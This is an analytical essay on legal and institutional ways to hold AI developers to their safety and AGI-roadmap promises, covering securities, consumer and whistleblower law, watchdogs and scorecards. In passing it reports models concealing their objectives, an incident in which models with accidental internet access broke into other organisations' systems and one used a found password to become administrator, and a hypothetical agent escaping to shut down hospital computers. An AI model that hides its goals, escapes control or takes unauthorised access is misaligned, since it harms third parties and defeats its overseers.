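| OpenAI will build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. | They don't cover the date, but a framework under SB 53 must address catastrophic risks from using such a system internally. |
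| Powerful systems will remain under human control. | Partly. Both sets of rules deal with loss of control, but a developer in California chooses its own safeguards. |
| An international organisation should be able to slow frontier development. | No |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI (2018 Charter). | No |

SB 53 also doesn't cover some dangers that roadmaps discuss. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident, so it excludes a gradual process in which a few companies gain great power or people hand over more and more decisions to AI.

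Leaving out some of these statements makes sense, because a state that fined OpenAI for missing a research deadline would give it a reason to rush. The Charter's promise is different because OpenAI made it to reduce the danger of a race. If OpenAI copied that promise into its safety framework, California could penalize the company for breaking it. But OpenAI would first have to answer Scott Alexander's question about who decides whether a rival qualifies.

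## Claims about future plans in investor and consumer law

The framework laws leave out most of what OpenAI promises in its roadmap, but older laws against misleading investors and customers cover a much wider range of statements. These laws penalize a developer for misleading people about its plan, but don't make it carry out the plan. Courts and regulators decide whether the developer misled anyone. The laws therefore help answer two of the five questions, who judges a breach and what follows from it, but only when the breach is a misleading statement.

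### When a statement about the future is false

Nobody can know today whether a prediction about 2028 will come true. But a prediction also tells listeners something about the present, and that part can be false on the day the company makes it. This can happen in three ways:

1. The speaker doesn't believe the prediction. For example, a chief executive forecasts an automated researcher by 2028 while telling colleagues that it will take until 2035.
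2. The prediction contains an untrue fact. "We will reach our goal because our agents already finish month-long projects alone" is false if they don't.
3. The speaker leaves out known facts that undercut the prediction, such as an internal study showing that progress has stalled.

The leading American case on such statements is *Omnicare*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2015. Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes. Before selling shares, it filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that said it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later sued over payments from drug makers that it considered kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued Omnicare over its statement about the contracts.

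The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, added that investors expect a company to have some proper basis for its opinion. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead them if it never asked a lawyer or knows that the government disagrees. It need not disclose every doubt, and Kagan gave the example of a junior lawyer who questions a practice that six senior colleagues have approved. By the same reasoning, a developer could publish a safety forecast without disclosing one researcher's worries, but it might mislead investors if it left out those of its head of safety.

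Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how an omission can change a statement's meaning, although the company was not using the report to sell shares. The public version left out how close Anthropic thought AI had come to doubling the pace of its research. If a company left similar information out of a registration statement, investors could reasonably argue that the missing facts mattered.

Someone who makes a promise also implies that they intend to keep it. If OpenAI's leaders never meant to give the superalignment team 20% of the company's computing power, their promise was false when they made it, but not if they meant it and later changed their minds. Some statements are too general for either test. American courts usually treat a phrase like "in service of humanity" as puffery, which is boasting that no sensible investor would rely on.

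### The safe harbour

Congress gave companies extra protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Its safe harbour covers forward-looking statements, including management's plans and objectives. A company can defeat an investor's lawsuit over such a statement in either of two main ways:

- It labelled the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful cautions about what could make the result different.
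- The investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

A warning that "our plans may change" is unlikely to count as a meaningful caution. A developer that predicts it will build an automated researcher would do better to disclose how often its agents still need help with day-long tasks.

The safe harbour doesn't protect false statements about the present, and it doesn't stop the SEC from suing. It also covers only companies that already file public reports, and it excludes initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. Excluding IPOs makes sense because investors have no history of public reports to check a new company's forecasts against. Companies holding IPOs still have some protection, because *Omnicare* protects honest opinions and courts take specific warnings into account.

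### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, opening the public part of its IPO. According to the cover, no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff review a filing before the sale, but they don't certify that its claims about safety are true.

Anthropic's S-1 filing devotes 93 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic wrote that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability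 to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

Nolan thought these were perhaps the wildest risk disclosures any company had made before going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was downplaying both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Both have a point, because the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but fairly mild for a company whose chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

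Anthropic promised investors very little about slowing down. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the company decides case by case whether to develop and release models, and that its assessments may lead it to delay, restrict or withhold one. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the industry-wide rules it supports could "affect how and when we develop or release new models". Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own. Investors therefore had fair warning of delays that might lose them money, but no promise of a delay to rely on.

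Anthropic revised the document three times in November. On November 2 it added that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). On November 10 it announced that it had met that definition.

*Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了* (梁, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Huxiu, compares the November 10 version with the previous one. Anthropic also moved the warning about models acting in unintended ways to the top of its risk factors and added an account of real incidents. During outside security tests, a configuration error had let four models reach the internet, and they entered other organisations' systems without permission. One used a password it had found to become an administrator.

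Anthropic had a legal reason to replace "may" with "did". Investors can sue over a registration statement that was misleading when it took effect, and Anthropic's took effect on November 18. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, the federal appeals court covering California ruled that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Investor law works well here because it gives companies a strong reason to correct a safety statement before a known date.

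If Anthropic's leaders had decided before November 18 on the model delay they announced on November 30, but had told investors only that a delay was possible, investors could have argued that the company left out a known fact. There is no public evidence that this happened, and investors would have had trouble showing a loss anyway, because the shares rose on the news.

### How much a false statement could cost

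Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). If a registration statement misstates an important fact, investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can generally recover the fall in value below what they paid, capped at the offering price, minus any part that the company proves had another cause. If a false safety claim cost buyers $1 a share, the total could reach $980 million. By comparison, California's maximum penalty for breaking a safety framework is $1 million per violation.

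The real figure could be much lower. In a 2023 case about the software company Slack, the Supreme Court confirmed that investors suing on this basis must show that their shares came from the registered offering. According to 梁, holders of up to 316 million other Anthropic shares could sell on the first day of trading, so someone who bought on the exchange might not be able to tell whether their shares came from the offering. They could still sue for ordinary securities fraud, but would have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

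Investors would find it even harder to enforce Anthropic's safety arrangements directly. One share can be enough to sue over a misleading prospectus, but Sharma reports that outside shareholders need at least 10% of the relevant votes, held for a year, to enforce the agreement behind the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### OpenAI's roadmap and its planned share sale

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares when OpenAI published its roadmap in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. *OpenAI官宣IPO后，Altman发文阐述“三大目标”*, by 赵, reports that OpenAI published the roadmap on June 8, after announcing that it was going ahead with an IPO. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recalls noting in June that OpenAI had also filed, and writes that its listing is now expected in 2027.

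The timing may partly explain why the plan's forecast of automated research is an "internal belief" about what "may" happen. US law restricts how companies promote themselves to investors before an offering, and lawyers tend to prefer cautious wording. But Altman and Pachocki also had reason to be cautious because nobody knows how fast the research will go.

OpenAI does not yet file public reports, so the roadmap doesn't qualify for the safe harbour. Investors who bought its shares privately could already sue for fraud if its leaders knowingly misled them. Once OpenAI files publicly, readers can compare what it said publicly in June with what it tells investors in filings it can be sued over.

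### Promises to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is important to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. Customers can't sue under the federal law themselves, but many states have similar laws that let them.

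The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. In 2012 it settled charges that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then let others see it. The settlement barred Facebook for 20 years from misrepresenting its privacy controls, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. A safety pledge could become binding in the same way if a developer broke it and then settled with the FTC.

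In January 2024, FTC staff warned that companies selling access to AI models could break the law by failing to keep their privacy commitments to customers. The agency does not appear to have brought a case over a voluntary pledge about AI safety. The closest case is California's unfair-competition lawsuit against OpenAI, which partly concerns the company's assurances about testing. The FTC's chairman helps lead the White House task force on the September accord, so the agency is well placed to notice if a signatory falsely claims to have met its commitments.

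So far, regulators have mostly challenged exaggerated claims about what AI products already do. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, when testing on general-purpose writing had found it 53% accurate. The SEC penalized the investment adviser Delphia in 2024 for claiming to use its clients' data in AI models when it did not. In 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by presenting purchases made by human workers as the work of AI. In each case, regulators could compare the claim with an existing product, which nobody can do yet with OpenAI's promise of a personal AGI for everyone.

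### What climate promises show

Courts have had more experience with companies' distant environmental goals. The campaign group Fossielvrij sued the airline KLM over its advertising, and in March 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found 15 of the 19 statements it examined misleading. Some claimed vague environmental benefits, while others exaggerated the effect of measures such as alternative fuels and tree planting.

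The court required KLM to be honest and concrete if it told consumers about its ambitions, but did not require it to reach a climate target, publish corrections or warn customers that flying is not sustainable. By that standard, a developer that advertised its models as staying "under human control" would have to explain what control meant and how much its current safeguards could achieve. Fossielvrij could also bring the case without being an affected passenger, whereas an American campaign group would often struggle to show that it had a right to sue.

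A European directive adopted in 2024 goes further. Under rules due to apply from September 27, 2026, a company that advertises its future environmental performance needs a public, realistic plan with measurable targets and dates. An independent expert must check the plan regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings. A similar rule for AI safety claims would answer the first two of the five questions much better than OpenAI's roadmap does. But regulators would first have to agree on what to measure, because companies have no unit for human control comparable to tonnes of carbon dioxide.

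Companies can also respond by promising less. New York's attorney general sued the meat company JBS over its promise to reach net zero emissions by 2040. When they settled in 2025, JBS agreed to pay $1.1 million and describe the target as a goal instead of a commitment. The new wording is more honest, but it gives the public less to hold the company to.

### Two sentences compared

Suppose a developer makes both of the statements below to investors and customers.

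| | "We believe AI may do much of our research by March 2028" | "Independent evaluators have full access to our models" |
|---|---|---|
| **Type of statement** | An opinion about the future | A fact about the present |
| **What could make it misleading** | Its leaders privately expect this to take until 2035, or know of results that make 2028 unrealistic | Evaluators can't examine a model that staff already use |
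| **Who could bring a claim** | Mainly investors or the SEC | Investors, customers, a competitor, the SEC, the FTC or a state attorney general |
| **Harm** | Investors paid too much for shares | Investors or customers paid too much, or a competitor lost sales |

The first statement would not be false even if AI were doing only 5% of the research in April 2028, because the developer said "may" and never defined "much". The developer might also have honestly believed it, so an investor who sued would need evidence such as a 2026 message in which the chief executive called the date impossible. The investor would also have to show that the statement had affected the share price.

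The second statement is a much better basis for a claim. If the evaluators could examine two released models but not a third that staff used every day, "full access" was untrue when the developer said it, whatever it hoped to arrange later. A hospital that paid $500,000 more for the developer's service because of the statement could try to recover the money under its contract or, in some states, under consumer law. Investors could sue if the shares fell when the truth came out. The FTC could act without waiting for the hospital or investors to sue.

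The developer could avoid most of this by writing "outside evaluators may test models that we select". This wording would not give evaluators more access, but customers and investors would know how limited that access is.

### People who bought nothing

Suppose an AI agent escapes during testing and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient is harmed as a result. The patient has bought neither the developer's shares nor its products, so securities law gives her no claim, and consumer law probably doesn't either. She might sue for negligence, but she would have to show that the developer's carelessness injured her, not just that it misled its investors.

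Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI needs a second prospectus because the first contains little about the risks to everyone else. A second prospectus would help people see those risks, but they would also need a right to act on that information.

Investors and the public may want opposite things. If a developer openly drops a promise to pause and releases a profitable model early, its shares may rise. In that case investors have no claim, because the developer has misled nobody and they have lost nothing, even if the public is in more danger.

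## Employees, watchdog groups and public scorecards

Investor law, consumer law and the framework laws all depend on someone finding out that a developer has broken a promise. Its own staff are usually the first to find out. In 2023, for example, only OpenAI's employees could know how much computing power the superalignment team was getting, and no law required the company to provide the share it had promised.

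Employees mainly help because they can see whether a developer kept its plan. Watchdog groups and scorecard publishers also judge the developer's conduct, but they can only penalize it through embarrassment.

A breach is more likely to be reported when more employees know about it. Suppose each employee who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 50 know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If only five know, it is just under 10%. In the earlier example, where keeping a promise costs $100 million and being caught breaking it costs $1 billion, a purely self-interested company would break its promise if five employees knew, but not if 50 did. A company can also make a report less likely by frightening employees. If each of the 50 becomes half as likely to report the breach, the chance of a report falls from 64% to 39%.

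### Crimes, dangers and broken promises

Whistleblower laws prohibit employers from punishing staff who make certain reports. Most were written for people who report crimes, but an AI developer can endanger the public or abandon its announced AGI plan without breaking the criminal law.

| What the employee reports | Example | Protection in California | Federal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breach of the law | The company lies to investors about its tests. | All employees | Depends on the kind of wrongdoing; securities fraud is covered |
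| A danger that breaks no law | Staff use a model that might escape its controls. | Some safety staff, if the danger is catastrophic | Generally none in private companies |
| A breach of a large developer's safety framework | The company skips a test that its framework requires. | All employees, because SB 53 makes the breach unlawful | Generally none |
| Any other broken promise | A safety team gets less computing power than the company announced. | None, unless the breach also falls into one of the rows above | Generally none |

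SB 53 made the biggest difference to the third row. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can now tell the state that a large developer has departed from its framework or misled people about it. She needs only "reasonable cause to believe" this, so she is still protected if she makes an honest and sensible mistake.

The second row is much narrower. It covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, which could mean most people who work on information security or just a few specialists. The danger must also meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so a risk of 49 deaths would be too small, as LawAI points out. Contractors get no protection. According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed them from the bill late in the process, one of the changes that prompted the headline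 of Winshell (2025), *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Developers often hire contractors to attack their models to find weaknesses, so the law leaves out some of the people most likely to notice a danger.

SB 53 gives an employee who sues for retaliation a strong advantage. Once she shows that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report, according to the statute's text on FindLaw. A court can also block the punishment while the case continues. But the state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000.

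Congress could fill some of these gaps. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) favours Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither proposal would cover every broken promise. An employee who knew that a safety team was short of computers, for example, would still have to explain what specific danger this created.

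### The terms OpenAI dropped

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning it, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused even though he had nearly $2 million at stake, about 200 times California's maximum penalty for retaliation. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from their promises.

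The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up such agreements and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish employees who revealed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. SB 53 has since met some of these requests. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to those who use it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. The law also bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but it doesn't ban every agreement not to criticise a company.

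### The three dismissals of autumn 2026

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its rules on handling information. OpenAI gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

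The three gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts:

- Korbak said the company told him, but would not put in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
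- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

All three denied leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's newest models were to monitor.

The two accounts agree that Balesni shared documents outside the company and that Wang opened a message she shouldn't have seen. The researchers say they acted within the norms of the time, and that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time". OpenAI says its policies were clear. It may have good reasons, including privacy, for not publishing the evidence against three individuals. But without the policies and that evidence, outsiders can't tell who is right. Neither can most of OpenAI's staff, who now have to guess what they may say to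 an evaluator.

California's whistleblower law would probably not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, even if they had concerned a catastrophic danger. The statute protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators.

Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict evaluators' access. OpenAI continued the work, announcing a new pilot with METR in November. It kept tight limits on evaluators' contact with staff in the pilots, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

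### What a thousand signatures can do

Employees take less of a risk when they speak together. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 people at frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The count passed 1,200 the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) and later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by SmarterX.

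The letter was unusually safe to sign because it contained no confidential information or accusations of broken promises, and Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist supported it. OpenAI also endorsed it, but wrote only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a statement reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The letter is good evidence of what staff believe, and the 394 OpenAI employees who signed it would be hard to dismiss or ignore. But it didn't commit any developer to slow down, so it gave outsiders no new promise to check.

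A single resignation may have had more effect on Congress. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September with a public warning that AI could become too powerful for people to control. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report that his departure was the main motive for a bipartisan Senate safety bill. That report relied on unnamed sources, and the hacking incidents of that summer surely mattered as well. New York's city council also asked Coxon to testify while it considered its own AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Coxon's warning was persuasive partly because he gave up his job to make it, whereas most signatories of the July letter agreed with their employers.

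### Archives and trackers

Watchdog groups work mainly from public information. In June 2025 the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published the OpenAI Files, an archive of documents, press reports and statements by former insiders. According to Shapiro's *‘OpenAI Files’ Push for Accountability in the Race to AGI*, the main complaints in the Files were that OpenAI was giving up its promise to cap investors' returns at 100 times their investment, had rushed safety tests, and had directors with possible conflicts of interest. The Files also list companies in Altman's personal portfolio whose business overlaps with OpenAI's.

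Collecting this material made it easier to compare OpenAI's promises with its later conduct. Little of it was new, though, and the claims are only as reliable as the reports behind them. OpenAI does not appear to have answered the Files point by point, and it completed its restructuring four months later without the cap. Shapiro also raises the objection that the archive covers only one company when the same concerns might apply to others. That is a fair criticism of the Files as a guide to the industry, but OpenAI made more promises than most of its rivals, so there was more to check.

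In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said the company wanted to know who funded the group and whom it had spoken to about the restructuring. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind its critics, and Johnston denied any connection with him. Answering such a demand takes up much of a small group's time, though a large company can treat it as routine.

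The Midas Project also runs a tracker, the AI Safety Watchtower, which looks for unannounced changes to companies' safety policies. In March 2025 the group noticed that Anthropic had removed its 2023 White House commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them and promised to add a section showing how its work matched them. This is a small but clear example of outside monitoring getting a company to respond. But a tracker compares texts, so it cannot detect when a company stops keeping a promise that it leaves online.

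### Grades for safety and transparency

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies using 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute gathered the evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−.

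The existential safety marks are the most relevant to AGI roadmaps because they cover whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of systems at least as capable as people. No company scored above a D. The overall grades partly obscure this, since good marks in other areas can offset a bad one. On the usual American scale, where a B is worth 3 points and a D 1, a company with five Bs and a D would still average 2.7.

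The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on how much they disclose about how they built a model, what it can do, and how people use it. There are 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides the best evidence that a score can change what companies do. The average score was 37 in October 2023. For the next edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The average score rose to 58 in May 2024, then fell by about 18 points in the 2025 edition. Part of the fall reflects a harder test, because the researchers had changed many of the indicators, but companies may also have lost interest in disclosing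 information. There is less evidence for the AI Safety Index. Its July 2025 edition noted that OpenAI was the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so after press reports about its exit agreements, so the press deserves more of the credit than any score.

The objection to SaferAI's scores, that they reward companies for publishing rather than for being careful, applies to these indexes too. For example, IBM's score doesn't show that it is better prepared for AGI than Anthropic, and IBM isn't trying to build the most capable models. Google DeepMind complained in 2025 that such ratings left out some of its safety work.

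The objection is weaker when people need to see the document itself. A company with an excellent secret plan for controlling superintelligence might deserve a better mark than a D, but nobody outside could rely on that plan. A scorecard would be more useful here if it gave separate marks for what a company had promised, what it had published as evidence, and what an outsider had confirmed, so that the company could raise the third mark only by letting an outsider check its claims.

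### A board like Meta's

Watchdogs and scorecards can't make a company do anything. An article in Just Security proposes filling this gap with independent oversight boards, modelled on the one that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. The proposal comes from a founding member of that board, who knows it firsthand but is also naturally sympathetic to it.

Meta's Oversight Board has 21 members and hears individual cases, and Meta has agreed to follow its decisions on them. For example, Meta restored an anti-scam video from the Taiwanese authorities after the board overruled its removal. The board's wider recommendations are not binding, but it publishes an assessment of how Meta has responded to them. Meta chose many of the first members, but the board now recruits its own. Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the board.

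The record of Meta's Oversight Board suggests that a company will accept binding decisions when each has little effect on its strategy, as with an order to restore one video. Meta made a much larger change in January 2025, when it ended third-party fact-checking in the United States. The board had no power to stop it and later criticized the company for acting hastily. A promise to delay a model is more like the fact-checking decision than the restoration of a video.

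A board of this kind could still settle disputes about what a developer's plan means. When OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an independent board could have read the framework, asked OpenAI for its test results and published a ruling within a few weeks. The ruling would have come too late for the launch, but it would have settled what the rule meant for the next model.

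Just Security proposes AI boards that choose their own members, act before harm occurs and draw money from an industry-wide fund. These changes would help. If six companies each paid a sixth of the budget, for example, no single company could close the board by withdrawing. But the board would also need a right to see internal records and enough technical staff to understand them. Meta's board can judge a video without either. And a company that agrees to binding decisions can usually withdraw, unless it has written the arrangement into its corporate charter or a contract that someone else can enforce.

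### An employee who knows

Suppose a developer has pledged in a blog post to spend 20% of its computing power on safety research, and an engineer sees from confidential usage logs that the real figure is 6%. The pledge isn't part of the company's safety framework, and the company has never claimed to be meeting it, so it has broken no law.

OpenAI's superalignment pledge was close to this, and even after the press reported a shortfall, OpenAI never had to produce any usage figures. The engineer has several routes, none of them good:

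| Route | Legal protection in California | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The company's anonymous channel | Doubtful, since SB 53's channel is for catastrophic dangers and breaches of the statute | Few people can see the logs, so managers may guess who she is |
| The board's safety committee | None specifically for missed pledges | Managers may treat her as disloyal |
| The attorney general | Only if she reasonably believes that the company is breaking the law, or if she is covered and reasonably believes that the danger is catastrophic | The state may have no power to act |
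| An embedded evaluator | None in SB 53 | She may lose her job, and the evaluator may be unable to publish what she says |
| A journalist or watchdog | None | Dismissal, and a lawsuit over the confidential information |
| Resigning and speaking in general terms | Little needed if she reveals nothing confidential and has signed no promise not to criticize the company | She loses her income, and the public gets no proof |

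Employees who take concerns to directors may still risk their jobs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, had given board members a memo criticizing the company's security. According to *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, he said OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. The main official reason was that he had shared a different document with outside researchers. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his departure.

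She should probably see her own lawyer first, because the company may have broken the law after all. It might have repeated the pledge in its safety framework or told investors that it was on track. If so, she could report a legal violation and gain much stronger protection. If not, she could ask the safety committee in writing how the company calculates the 20%. This would reveal nothing to outsiders, give the directors a chance to correct the problem, and create a record that the company knew. But if the story later reaches the press, she will be the first suspect, even if she wasn't the source.

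Outsiders can help an engineer who knows her company is missing a target, without learning any secrets themselves. A watchdog could ask every developer each quarter whether it is keeping each of its dated or numerical pledges, and publish the replies. A company that was missing its target would have to admit it, refuse to answer, or give a false answer. A false answer about how it manages catastrophic risk could violate SB 53, and the engineer could then report it to the attorney general with legal protection.

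A developer that meant its pledges could also protect her directly, with a promise such as this one:

> Any employee or contractor who thinks we are not keeping a published commitment may tell our safety committee or an outside evaluator that we name publicly, and may show them confidential evidence. We will not punish anyone for doing so honestly, and no agreement with us forbids it. The evaluator may publish whether we are keeping the commitment, but not our technical secrets.

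Under this rule, the public would learn that the company was missing its pledge, but the logs would stay confidential. The company would have to write the rule into its employment contracts so that employees could sue if dismissed for using it.
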